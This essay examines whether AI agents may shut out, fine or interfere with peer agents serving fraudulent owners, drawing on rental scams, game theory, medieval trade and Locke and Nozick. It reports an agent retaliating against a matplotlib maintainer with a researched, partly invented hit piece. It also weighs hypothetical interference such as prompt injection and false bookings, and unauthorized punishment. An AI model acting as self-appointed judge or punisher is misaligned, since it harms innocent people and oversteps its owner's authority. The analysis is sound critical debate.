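# Peer sanctions against AI agents that serve harmful owners: protection or vigilantism

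## AI agents, their owners and the sanctions open to their peers

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone over many steps, using tools, messages or money. People and firms have begun to send such agents into shared markets and networks, where some defraud, deceive or break rules for whoever runs them. A peer sanction is any penalty that other agents impose on an agent for its actions, from a refused deal to a fine. Supporters say these sanctions protect honest users, while critics see them as vigilantism.

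In a hypothetical rental market, a letting firm runs an agent that advertises flats the firm does not have, answers questions and asks for a $1,000 deposit to hold a flat until the move-in date. Would-be tenants also have agents, which search listings, question landlords and pay deposits up to a set limit. One tenant's agent finds the same address for sale on another site under a different name. A second agent asks for a viewing and gets only excuses. A third learns that somebody else has already paid a deposit on the same flat for the same month. None of the three has proof of fraud, and each works for a different person.

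Rental scams are common. The US Federal Trade Commission counted nearly 65,000 reports of them between January 2020 and June 2025, with about $65 million in losses and a median loss of $1,000 (*Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses*, 2025). Scammers often copy a genuine listing, put in their own contact details and press for money before the renter has seen the place. The genuine listing usually stays up, so an agent that finds two advertisements for one address has to work out which is false. If the tenants' agents pick wrongly, they punish a landlord who is already a victim. This is a false positive, meaning a sanction on an agent that broke no rule.

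The agents in the example go somewhat beyond current practice. The renters in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) used chatbots to compare towns and draw up shortlists, then read reviews and toured buildings themselves. RENX's *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations* reports a claim by the software vendor EliseAI that one in six US apartment units uses its platform, which handles inquiries, tours and lease renewals for landlords. The closest precedent for a market with agents on both sides is *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week classifieds market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its own staff. Agents built on its Claude models bargained for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents like this in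 the real world, and says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people do not yet exist. The participants were colleagues who met afterwards to swap the goods, so they had a strong reason not to sell items they did not own, a check that the rental market lacks.

### Agent, owner and peer

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts earlier software agents, which followed goals and plans that programmers wrote, with agents built on large language models, whose behavior comes from a trained network that is hard to inspect. A tenant's agent therefore has little evidence about a rental agent beyond listings, messages and payments. Even full access to the rental agent might not settle the matter, since the firm may have given it only a list of addresses and an instruction to collect deposits.

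The owner is the person or firm an agent acts for; lawyers and much of the technical literature say "principal". The law of agency gives the agent duties toward that person. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, turns five of them into checks on an agent's conduct:

- loyalty: never bind the owner to terms worse than the owner's limit;
- obedience: take binding steps only within the authority the owner gave;
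- confidentiality: keep the owner's sensitive facts and bargaining limit private;
- candor: make no false factual claims on the owner's behalf;
- diligence: pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

An agent that advertises nonexistent flats breaches its duty of candor. An agent's owner is best placed to enforce its duties, but here the owner wants the deposits that the false advertisements bring in.

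An AI agent's peer is another agent in the same market or network that acts for a different owner, or on a separate task, and has no authority over it. A letting firm can instruct its agent or switch it off. The platform that lists the firm's properties can suspend the agent under terms the firm accepted, and a court or regulator can act under statute. A tenant's agent has none of these powers, because its authority comes from the tenant and covers the tenant's business.

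### The ladder of responses

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to breaking or following a norm. Sanctions can come from institutions or from peers, meaning other members of a society. The dispute concerns negative peer sanctions. The tenants' agents have seven possible responses, in rough order of severity.

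| Response | Who decides | Who pays | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the deal | One agent, within its owner's instructions | The firm loses one deposit; the tenant may lose a real flat | Yes, while the offer stands |
| Warn others | One agent | The firm, in lost inquiries; the sender, if the firm retaliates | Partly: a correction may not reach everyone who saw the warning |
| Report to a human or platform | The human or platform that receives the report | The reporter, in effort; the firm, if the decision goes against it | Usually, if the recipient will reconsider |
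| Share a blocklist | Whoever keeps the list, and each agent that relies on it | Every listed owner | Partly: the keeper can delete an entry, but copies may survive |
| Exclude jointly | Many agents together | The firm loses the market; its honest customers lose a supplier | Only if enough agents change course |
| Impose a fine or loss | Whoever holds the money, or agents that pay to punish | The firm, and often the punisher | Money can go back; lost business may not |
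| Interfere with the target's work | The interfering agent or agents | The firm, its customers and perhaps the platform | Often not |

The order is not strict. A report can harm the firm less than a public warning, because the recipient can check it before anyone acts.

Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) assigns point values to several of these responses in a simulated market. In it, 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods, and each unit of a good that an agent needs is worth 3 points to it. Agents can reject trades and broadcast warnings without losing points, but a warning carries the sender's name and exposes it to retaliation. An agent that files a formal complaint loses 1 point. If the adjudicator finds the defendant guilty, the defendant loses 5 points and the victim receives 3; if the complaint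 is false or invalid, the filer loses another 2. Direct punishment takes 3 points from the target for every point the punisher spends, and the target never learns who did it. Agents can also cut a trading link and later request new ones. Ng and Shen offered complaints, direct punishment and link-cutting in separate runs, so no agent had to choose among all three.

Declining a deal has a downside even when there is no fee. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent, includes an item that an agent can fail only by refusing too much. A tenant's agent that rejects every listing with a blemish will lose no deposits, but it won't find the tenant a flat.

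A refusal to deal is one agent's decision, whereas exclusion is a refusal that many agents share, so that the target loses access to the network. Forty agents that each spot the duplicate listing and refuse to deal do about as much damage to the firm as forty agents that follow one blocklist. But the blocklist may rest on only one agent's check, which is much weaker evidence than forty separate checks.

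Exclusion also comes in degrees. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a scheme in which a platform first confines an offending agent to a few trading partners or a walled-off market, then removes it for a fixed period, and bars it permanently for repeated or severe violations. They also note that a developer can get around exclusion by changing an agent slightly and deploying it under a new name with a clean reputation. This re-entry, the return of an excluded owner under a new agent identity, makes the last column of the table lopsided. A fraudulent firm can undo its own exclusion in an afternoon, while an honest firm that wants its old name back has to persuade the agents that shut it out.

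*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes to close that route by tying every agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent may enter the market. It would also require agents to post a bond, which would go to an insurance pool or the injured party if an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. This differs from a fine that peers levy on their own initiative, because the owner accepted the terms on entry and someone other than the accuser decides whether the agent did wrong.

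Interference is the most severe response. The tenants' agents might book every viewing slot under false names, or plant text in their messages that causes the rental agent to stop taking payments. Anthropic lists the second technique, prompt injection, among the security concerns that agent markets could bring. Either tactic would also harm any genuine customers of the firm and might break the law.

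### Which responses amount to vigilantism

In *The Politics of Vigilantism*, the political scientist Regina Bateson (2021) defines vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". The conduct must be outside the law, though it need not break it. It must consist of preventing, investigating or punishing, so an attitude or a belief is not enough. It must also respond to an offense, meaning a perceived crime or a perceived breach of an authoritative norm.

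MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, objects that Bateson's definition leaves open who decides what counts as a wrong. He also finds it too broad, since it would probably cover someone who keeps track of a neighbor's parking violations. The most widely cited alternative, by the criminologist Les Johnston, requires the use or threat of force, which would exclude nearly everything on the ladder. MacDonald doubts that requirement too, because economic harm can hurt its target as badly as physical harm. His point seems right for software that deals in messages and money, and Bateson's definition is more useful here, as long as its breadth is kept in mind.

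Declining a deal hardly counts as vigilantism. The agent is protecting its own owner's money, whereas MacDonald notes that most of the social science literature treats vigilantism as an impersonal defense of a community's norms. The refusal "prevents" an offense only in the very literal sense that locking a door does.

A warning is closer to the parking case. It fits Bateson's definition because it aims to prevent harm to others and nobody has authorized it, yet few people would call a truthful warning vigilantism. The FTC mentions, with apparent approval, that scam warnings posted inside some homes have alerted renters. A report leaves punishment to the recipient, and the FTC asks the public for reports, but the investigation behind a report may still count as vigilantism. An agent that poses as a dozen tenants to gather evidence is investigating, not just passing on what it witnessed during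 its own deal.

A blocklist that records one agent's experience, which others may weigh or ignore, is a lasting warning. Once most agents obey the list automatically, an entry works as a penalty, and whoever keeps the list has power over every firm in the market. Bateson describes vigilantism as an exercise of power, and that description begins to fit the rental case at this point.

Joint exclusion can meet all three parts of the definition. The agents respond to a perceived fraud, they prevent more of it and punish the firm by taking away its customers, and no law or contract gives them that role. The firm also gets no hearing, a basic element of due process, unless someone arranges one. If the platform's terms provide for exclusion and the firm accepted them, "extralegal" no longer fits well. Likewise, a fine is a contractual penalty if the firm forfeits a bond under agreed terms, but a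 loss that peers inflict on their own authority is the clearest case of punishment on the ladder. Unauthorized interference to stop or punish the fraud is vigilantism on any reading of Bateson.

### Three kinds of offense

The rental agent has been accused of fraud, which is a crime, but other conduct breaks only a platform's rules. Suppose the platform requires every deposit to pass through its own escrow account, and a firm with real flats takes deposits directly to save the fee. Nobody loses a home, but the firm has broken terms it agreed to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from online retail, where a marketplace's terms forbid price collusion. The sellers' agents are not told to collude, but each watches its competitors' prices and how demand responds. If the marketplace has made no preparations, prices settle well above the competitive level and customers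 pay them. In a prepared marketplace, monitoring of the agents' written reasoning exposes the collusion, and the sellers must inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If that monitoring misses it, the marketplace's own checks on pricing patterns detect the matching price rises and trigger an automatic suspension from trading, so the marketplace that wrote the rule can also enforce it.

A custom among agents is a private convention if no law, owner or platform has adopted it. For example, tenants' agents might come to expect every rental agent to disclose what the last tenant paid, and begin to avoid those that do not. A rental agent that keeps the figure confidential on its owner's instructions would then lose business for doing its duty.

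Researchers have built agents that learn conventions from sanctions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021) defines a sanctioning opportunity as a situation in which one agent can reward or punish another, and a disapproval event as one in which the agent chooses to punish. All agents know which events count as sanctions, so a learner can infer the norm from which conduct is punished. The definition of a disapproval event does not require the punished conduct to have harmed anyone.

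Bateson's definition also fits private conventions poorly. If no authority backs the norm, breaching it is arguably not an offense, and agents that punish the breach are not vigilantes in her sense. This hardly counts in their favor, because they would be imposing their own rule on other people's businesses, while a vigilante who punishes fraud at least enforces a rule that the public has adopted.

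There are three positions on what the tenants' agents should do. The argument for peer enforcement is that agents should be free to shut out and penalize an agent that serves a fraudulent owner, because official enforcement will often come too late. The argument against it is that agents should do their own owners' business and leave policing other owners to people and institutions with legal authority. A middle position is that agents should refuse to take part in suspected wrongdoing and report it, but leave every punishment to someone else.

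## The case for letting agents shut out those that serve fraud

Supporters of peer enforcement argue first that agents can act sooner than platforms or courts. In the rental example, the tenant's agent discovers that the flat is for sale under another name before any official does, and within minutes it can refuse the deal and warn other agents. A platform has to wait for a complaint and then find someone to investigate. A court needs a claimant, a defendant it can locate and a hearing, and a lost deposit of $1,000 seldom justifies the cost. Meanwhile the firm goes on collecting deposits. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of game theory on how large groups keep their members honest, Wolitzky (2022) notes that the legal system deals with only the most egregious cases on eBay and Airbnb. These marketplaces rely on ratings that warn off a cheat's future customers.

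Supporters also argue that an agent that knowingly deals with a fraudster helps it. The deposit pays for the next false advertisement, and a completed deal gives the firm a reference to show the next tenant. The argument does not cover an agent that pays in good faith, which is a victim, or one that has seen only a duplicate listing and does not yet know that there is a fraud. It also weakens as the deal gets further from the fraud. If the firm has some real flats, a tenant who rents one gets what he pays for, and his rent may or may not finance the false listings. The agent stops helping once it walks away, so complicity justifies refusing to deal but not fining anyone.

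An agent that refuses to deal with a fraudulent firm is also defending its owner. A tenant's agent has a duty to protect the tenant's money, and the firm has no claim on that money until the two sides agree. Few critics would dispute this. Supporters extend the argument to shared warnings. A tenant's agent will meet most landlords only once, so it needs other agents' experience because its own comes too late to protect its owner. But an agent that joins a boycott of the firm after finding its owner a flat is no longer defending its owner.

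Sometimes no single authority can stop the firm. It may be registered in one country, advertise on platforms in two others and take payment through a fourth. Each platform can remove it only from its own site, and a court order from one country may have little effect in another. Supporters say the realistic alternative in such cases is no enforcement, so it is unfair to compare peer enforcement with a well-run court. This is a good argument when no single authority can stop the firm, but a weaker one when the false listing is on a platform that could suspend the firm the same day.

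### When fraud pays

The arguments above do not explain why an agent should shun a firm that does not threaten its own owner. Supporters answer that fraud becomes unprofitable when agents collectively refuse to deal with firms that commit it, and a short calculation gives the conditions under which this is true.

Suppose a firm earns v from honest trade in each period, and a fraud would bring it an extra gain G, once. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values next period's income compared with this period's. At δ = 0.9, an income of 10 next month is worth 9 today. If the network learns of the fraud, every agent refuses to deal with the firm from the next period on, and the firm loses

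δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

The network learns of the fraud only with probability p, so fraud pays only when

G > p · δv/(1 − δ).

With v = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the lost trade is worth 90 and the expected loss is 45, so a fraud is profitable only if it brings in more than 45.

If victims keep quiet, p is zero. A tenant who meets the firm only once has no future business to withhold, so his refusal costs the firm nothing. Sharing information raises p. Suppose each agent that examines a listing has a 20% chance of recognizing the fraud. If one agent looks and tells the rest, the expected loss is 18. If three agents look independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one recognizes the fraud is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the expected loss rises to 44. With ten agents, it is about 80. Agents built on the same language model will tend to miss the same frauds, so in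 practice p would probably rise more slowly.

Delay weakens the threat of a boycott. If the boycott starts ten periods later, the firm discounts every lost payment by a further factor of 0.9¹⁰, and the expected loss falls from 45 to about 16. The firm can also repeat the fraud before the boycott starts, and collect G each time. On these numbers, a fast response by peers may deter more than a guaranteed response by a court a year later.

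### How strangers learn whom to avoid

The formula assumes that agents will give up business with a firm that never cheated them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, examined when self-interested people would do this in a community whose members keep changing partners. He found an example in which they can sustain cooperation even if each person knows only their own experience. Wolitzky explains that this works through contagion, in which everyone starts out honest, but a trader who meets a cheat begins to cheat all later partners, who then do the same. The cheating spreads until it reaches the original cheat, so a patient trader prefers not to start it.

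Contagion would be a bad way to run a rental market because it punishes everyone for one firm's fraud. It is also fragile. Wolitzky describes results he and Takuo Sugaya proved for populations in which each player has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. When partners are anonymous and the population is large enough, the average payoff falls close to what universal cheating would produce, however patient the others are. Recognizing one's partner helps little if any given pair seldom meets. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip, telling each other before they trade what they think of everyone else.

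Kandori's other main result is closer to what supporters want. If each trader carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or license, and the community revises the labels systematically, it can reach any outcome that benefits all its members. A blocklist entry is such a label, but someone still has to collect the information behind it, and other agents have to check the list.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model of how medieval merchants might have managed this. A merchant who sold poor goods at a fair and then left for home was out of reach, because nobody could seize his property across that distance. In the model, merchants never meet the same partner twice, and a private judge, the "law merchant", keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Each deal goes through these steps:

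1. Each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated may complain, at a cost, but only if he paid for the check beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages if the complaint is valid, but has no power to collect them.
5. The cheat pays, or goes on the record, and later merchants who check refuse to trade with him.

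Merchants do their part out of self-interest. One who skips the check loses the right to complain, so his partner cheats him. A cheat pays the damages because paying lets him go on trading, and his future trade is worth more to him than the damages. The deterrence condition is the one above with p = 1 and v = 1 − Q, where 1 is the profit from an honest deal and Q is the cost of the check. In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, the check costs a third of that profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and cheating earns seven times as much as honesty. At δ = 0.9 the lost trade is worth 0.67 × 9, or about 6, which just matches the extra gain from cheating. An AI agent could consult a shared record for almost nothing, so the condition should be easier to meet than it was for a merchant.

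Milgrom and colleagues begin with a simpler, harsher model in which everyone already knows who cheated, and a merchant who does not join a boycott is boycotted too. Under that rule in the rental market, a tenant's agent that rented a real flat from the blacklisted firm would lose access to other landlords, even though neither it nor its owner had defrauded anyone. Self-defense cannot justify shutting out that agent, and complicity justifies it only if renting a real flat counts as helping with the fraud.

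The judge can also abuse his position, for instance by threatening to record a false judgment against an honest merchant who won't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can defeat this threat under certain conditions by refusing to pay and taking their business away, but they think it would be harder to stop a merchant with a genuine unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it.

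Their model does not imply that private enforcement is better than courts. They suggest that state enforcement eventually replaced it partly because it was cheaper, since traders no longer had to pay for a check before every deal once courts could seize property.

### What medieval merchants actually did

The model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, the center of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Historians have since disputed this part of the account. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating, so reputation was not the only means of enforcement. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a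 review for the website Truth on the Market, adds that some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that such a system worked in practice, though the model still shows that one could.

Supporters have a better historical case in the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could steal the goods or lie about the price they fetched. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued from merchants' letters and other papers that the traders handled this risk through a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one member risked losing the business of them all. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), he added a game-theoretic model in which the coalition had its own channel for sharing information.

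Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call this account "untenable". They say that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agency agreements, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that less than 1% of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he added that the works his critics cite contain only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts. By his account, Edwards and Ogilvie now argue that selection bias makes the documents useless for measuring how much the courts mattered. If they are right about that, the documents can't be used to measure how much reputation mattered either.

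The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that the traders used courts, which made misconduct public and helped to define it. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally. Reputation seems to have worked alongside courts, but it is much less certain that it could have replaced them.

One disputed case should worry supporters more than the argument over courts. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily canceled their dealings with him, though Edwards and Ogilvie dispute the distance and several other details. Abūn complained that somebody had written to his correspondent based on hearsay, and that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica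 Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or extending his network. If she is right, the case Greif uses to show the strength of the boycott also shows that a boycott could continue after the accused had been cleared.

### Paying to punish

Refusing a bad deal usually saves money, but punishing someone often leaves the punisher worse off. A purely selfish agent would therefore leave punishment to others, but people are not that selfish. Fehr and Gächter tested this in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) with a public goods game, in which each player is given money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. In some games, the players could then pay to fine one another.

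Many players paid to fine others, usually those who had contributed little. If players had cared only about money, none would have done so, and the option would have changed nothing. The threat alone immediately raised contributions, which averaged close to 60% of the endowment with punishment and slightly more than 50% without it. Fehr and Gächter report that cooperation flourished where punishment was possible and broke down where it was not.

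The experiment supports the claim that peers can keep each other in line without a central authority, but the result applies less easily to the tenants' agents. Fehr and Gächter trace the punishments to negative emotions toward people who did not contribute. An AI agent may have no equivalent, and its developer or owner would have to give it a reason to punish. The players also spent their own money, whereas a tenant's agent would be spending the tenant's. An agent that spends this money to punish a stranger's landlord without the tenant's permission fails in its duty of obedience, even if the cause is good.

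### Ostracism in networks of software agents

Researchers tested peer enforcement on software agents well before agents ran on language models. In *Decentralised Enforcement in Multiagent Networks*, Perreau de Pinninck Bas (2010) studied networks in which each agent is connected only to the agents it knows and reaches the rest through them. An agent that objects to another's conduct can block it by refusing to connect it to others. Each block leaves the offender with fewer partners, and enough blocks ostracize it.

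His case for decentralization is partly political. The introduction opens with the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's warning that absolute power would corrupt even the most ardent revolutionary, and his supervisors write in the foreword that central enforcement gives too much power to one peer or a few. His practical reasons are that a central enforcer can become a bottleneck and that its designers cannot easily write rules that suit every user.

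In his simulations, blocking raised agents' average satisfaction with their interactions. He tested settings ranging from closed networks with a shared description of proper behavior to open ones in which each agent judged for itself. He also developed reputation systems to withstand common attacks, such as spreading lies about a rival or creating many false identities to support one's own story.

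These results are encouraging for supporters, but satisfaction is a peculiar measure of success. Perreau de Pinninck Bas defines security as the degree of satisfaction in interactions with others. By that definition, a network would look more secure if its members drove out an agent for breaking a custom that no law or owner had approved. The simulations are evidence that blocking can give agents more of what they expect from each other, but this matches what the public wants only if the agents expect the right things.

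### What the argument needs

Exclusion has to follow the owner, because an excluded firm that can return under a new name loses only the difference between what an established firm earns and what a newcomer earns. If newcomers earn 8 per period instead of 10, the v in the formula falls to 2 and the expected loss drops from 45 to 9. Wolitzky describes a partial remedy in which newcomers trade on worse terms until they have proved themselves, though this applies to honest newcomers too.

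The information also has to be accurate. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that a partnership can easily fail when both sides act in good faith, and that the standard models cope badly when this happens often. Such errors hurt honest firms, and they also weaken the deterrent. Let e be the chance, in each period, that the network excludes an honest firm by mistake. The expected loss from a single fraud becomes

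δ(p − e)v/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

With e at 5% and the other numbers unchanged, it falls from 45 to about 28. An agent's future from staying honest is worth less if it may be excluded by mistake, and honesty protects it less from exclusion.

Accurate information depends on honest reports, which people may not make if they fear retaliation. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers, probably to prevent retaliation.

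Finally, the owner has to feel the loss. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation of pricing agents in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty was built directly into those agents' learning rule. But a boycott affects a rental agent only through its owner's income, and an agent with fixed instructions will keep advertising the same flats until somebody changes those instructions.

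A boycott gives a firm with a large honest business a strong reason to stop the fraud. The firm in the rental example has no flats, so it has no honest trade to lose (v in the formula is zero), and no boycott will persuade it to become honest. Tenants' agents can still protect their owners by refusing to pay it deposits, for as long as they can recognize it.

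## The case that this is vigilantism

Critics of peer enforcement object when agents with no legal authority over a firm decide that it is guilty and set out to punish it. They can still accept that boycotts deter fraud, and that a tenant's agent should keep the tenant's deposit away from a firm it distrusts.

### Judges in their own cause

John Locke set out the problem in the seventeenth century, in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He begins with a state of nature, in which people have moral duties to one another but no government. Somebody has to enforce those duties, so Locke lets everyone punish offenders as much as is needed to prevent further offenses. In chapter 2, he anticipates the objection that people who judge their own cases will favor themselves and their friends, and that anger will lead them to punish others too harshly. He grants that civil government is the proper remedy.

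According to Chapter 9, the state of nature lacks a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a just sentence. The tenants' agents have much the same problem. The law against fraud is clear enough, but no rule sets how many canceled viewings will get a letting firm blacklisted. The agents aren't impartial either. If a warning scares other applicants away from a flat, the sender's owner has fewer rivals for it, and an agent working for a competing landlord gains even more when the firm disappears. The agents have some power, since they can take away the firm's customers, but they can't seize the $1,000 and return it to the tenant who lost it.

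Supporters can cite Locke too. A firm that works across four countries, beyond the practical reach of any court, operates in something close to a state of nature, where Locke thinks private punishment is legitimate. He also points out that an absolute monarch judges his own cases while commanding a whole people. A platform that suspends a firm for avoiding the platform's escrow fee has a similar conflict of interest.

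Critics can answer from chapter 9 of the Second Treatise, where Locke says that people who join a political society entirely give up the power to punish. A tenant who lives under a legal system therefore has no such power to pass on to his agent, whose only authority comes from him. This argument is strong wherever a court or regulator could act, but it will be less convincing to a tenant who would have to spend more than his deposit to go to court.

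### Punishing without knowing

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts from Locke's state of nature and asks when others may stop a person from enforcing his own rights. His answer depends on how that person decides who is guilty. Nozick thinks everyone has a right to information showing that the procedure about to be used on them is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use. People who aren't given this information may resist, so no one has to cooperate with someone who identifies thieves by reading tea leaves.

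It is less obvious that a guilty person may resist. Nozick asks what such a person would be defending himself against, other than "too high a probability of a punishment he deserves". He leaves open whether the guilty have a right to a fair procedure, and offers an argument that works even if they do not:

1. Punishing someone violates his rights unless he is guilty.
2. Anyone who knows this may not punish until he has established guilt from the best feasible position for doing so.
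3. A punisher who relies on an unreliable method has not established guilt.

The punisher therefore acts wrongly even if the target turns out to be guilty. Nozick adds that an agency protecting the target may punish the punisher for this either way.

The second step is the difficult one for the tenants' agents. An agent that finds a duplicate listing knows that one of the two advertisers is probably lying. The platform holds both advertisers' identity documents and payment records, so it is better placed to find out which. If the agent floods the rental firm with false bookings without asking the platform to check, it does wrong by Nozick's standard even if the firm is a fraud.

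But Nozick says people in a state of nature must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own, even imperfect ones, and may forbid only those that are far riskier. The objection therefore depends on how often agents are wrong, and it would be much weaker if they proved about as accurate as a platform's own staff.

The argument also applies only to acts that would violate an innocent person's rights. Nozick says that making others worse off is not enough to justify forbidding an act. The firm has no right to any particular tenant's business, so an agent doesn't need proof of guilt to decline a deal. Nor does it need proof of guilt to pass on a true account of what happened. Nozick's argument rules out unauthorized fines and interference on weak evidence, but it does not obviously rule out a boycott.

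Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2025), in *Injustice and the Right to Punish*, place a related limit on unjust states. Because such a state lacks legitimacy, they argue, it may punish only acts that are wrong by direct moral standards, and only after a minimally fair legal procedure. Agents have no more legitimacy than an unjust state, and probably less. By analogy, they would need a fair procedure before penalizing anyone. They might then have some case for penalizing the theft of deposits, but a much weaker one for penalizing a firm that avoids an escrow fee or breaks a private convention.

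### A boycott without a hearing

Due process means notice of the charge, a chance to answer it, an impartial decision, a proportionate penalty and an appeal. Joint exclusion does badly on all five, and the harm is clearest when the target is innocent. For example, if a scammer copies an honest firm's listing, the tenants' agents might blacklist the honest firm by mistake.

The firm receives no notice. Inquiries stop, which at first looks like a slow week. If the firm works out what has happened, it can produce the title deeds, but the agents that would need to see them no longer answer its messages. Whichever agent first raised the alarm made the decision, perhaps on behalf of a tenant who wanted the flat, and the others followed.

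The size of the penalty does not depend on the seriousness of the offense. In the earlier calculation, exclusion cost a firm 90 in lost trade. It would cost the same whether the firm had stolen a deposit or dodged a small fee, because the loss depends on how many agents join the boycott and how long they keep it up. Enforcing Locke's limit, that punishment should go only as far as prevention requires, requires someone who can stop the boycott at that point, and so does granting an appeal. Even a successful appeal may come too late, as it seems to have done for the Maghribi trader Abūn ben Sadaqa.

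Supporters have a good reply to part of this objection, which is that people refuse deals all the time without giving anyone a hearing. A renter who dislikes the tone of a landlord's email can look elsewhere, and nobody thinks he owes the landlord notice, reasons or an appeal. It would be strange to demand more of his agent. This fully justifies an agent's decision to decline a deal, even if many other agents independently decline the same one. Supporters have to defend reports differently, by arguing that a report can lead to a hearing and doesn't replace one.

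The reply is weaker for an agent that refuses only because other agents do. Relying on others is not wrong in itself, since people follow bad reviews too. But a renter who reads reviews can still take a flat that suits him, and the landlord can usually see the reviews and respond. Once most agents obey a list that the firm cannot see, their refusals are no longer comparable to an ordinary refusal. The list then determines whether the firm can do business at all, and people expect a hearing for that kind of decision.

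### When nobody decided

Even a firm that has proved its innocence may be unable to recover its losses from anyone. Suppose it has 20 flats to let, the agents of 1,000 tenants all decline them, and each empty flat costs the firm $2,500, for a total loss of $50,000. Normally 20 of those tenants would have signed, so each refusal cost the firm $50 on average, which is too little to sue over. The firm also cannot show which 20 would have signed, and every tenant can truthfully say that their agent only passed over a flat.

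If a platform had suspended the firm, there would be one decision, one record of the reasons and one company to ask for damages. The 1,000 refusals together cause a large harm that nobody is answerable for.

Nozick describes the same pattern in his discussion of risk. Acts that are each too unlikely to cause harm to worry anyone can together make people afraid. If different people perform them, no one person is responsible for the fear. Nozick sees a case for prohibiting the combination, but thinks banning every act in it would be too strict. Choosing which acts to allow requires a central body, which a state of nature lacks. A rental platform could play that role, for example by limiting how many agents may rely on the same list.

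Elsewhere in the book, however, Nozick gives supporters an argument. He holds that a group has no rights beyond those of its members, but that members may do together what each has a right to do alone. On this view, if one agent may decline, a thousand may decline together, and the resulting exclusion needs no separate justification.

On this view, nobody has wronged the firm, so nobody answers for its loss. That seems right when the agents decide separately. It fails when they agree to refuse, or shut out agents that will not join them, because making and enforcing an agreement are acts beyond each agent's own refusal. There is also somebody to hold responsible for those acts, such as the keeper of the list or the agent that supplied a false entry.

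Decisions that agents make separately may not be independent. If most of the 1,000 agents run on the same language model, one error in that model could cause most of the refusals. The model's developer would then be the closest thing to a decision-maker, even though it has never heard of the firm.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A February 2026 case gives some idea of what private punishment by an agent looks like. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes rejecting a code change from MJ Rathbun, an agent that ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw. The project required a human who understood each contribution, and maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers to learn on.

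After searching Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, the agent responded with a public blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), proposed documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologized.

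Shambaugh's case illustrates Locke's worry, although he is a person, so this was not a peer sanction against an agent serving a bad owner. The agent whose code he had rejected acted as accuser and judge, and it published its verdict without hearing from him. It accused him of discriminating against AI contributors, which matplotlib had no rule against. Shambaugh at first called the attack ineffectual, but he later reported that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

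Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent. In a follow-up post, he contrasted this with an error by the technology news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error, its reporter apologized, and readers knew whom to blame. Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable, unaccountable" and asked for rules that would tie agents to their operators and make those operators liable.

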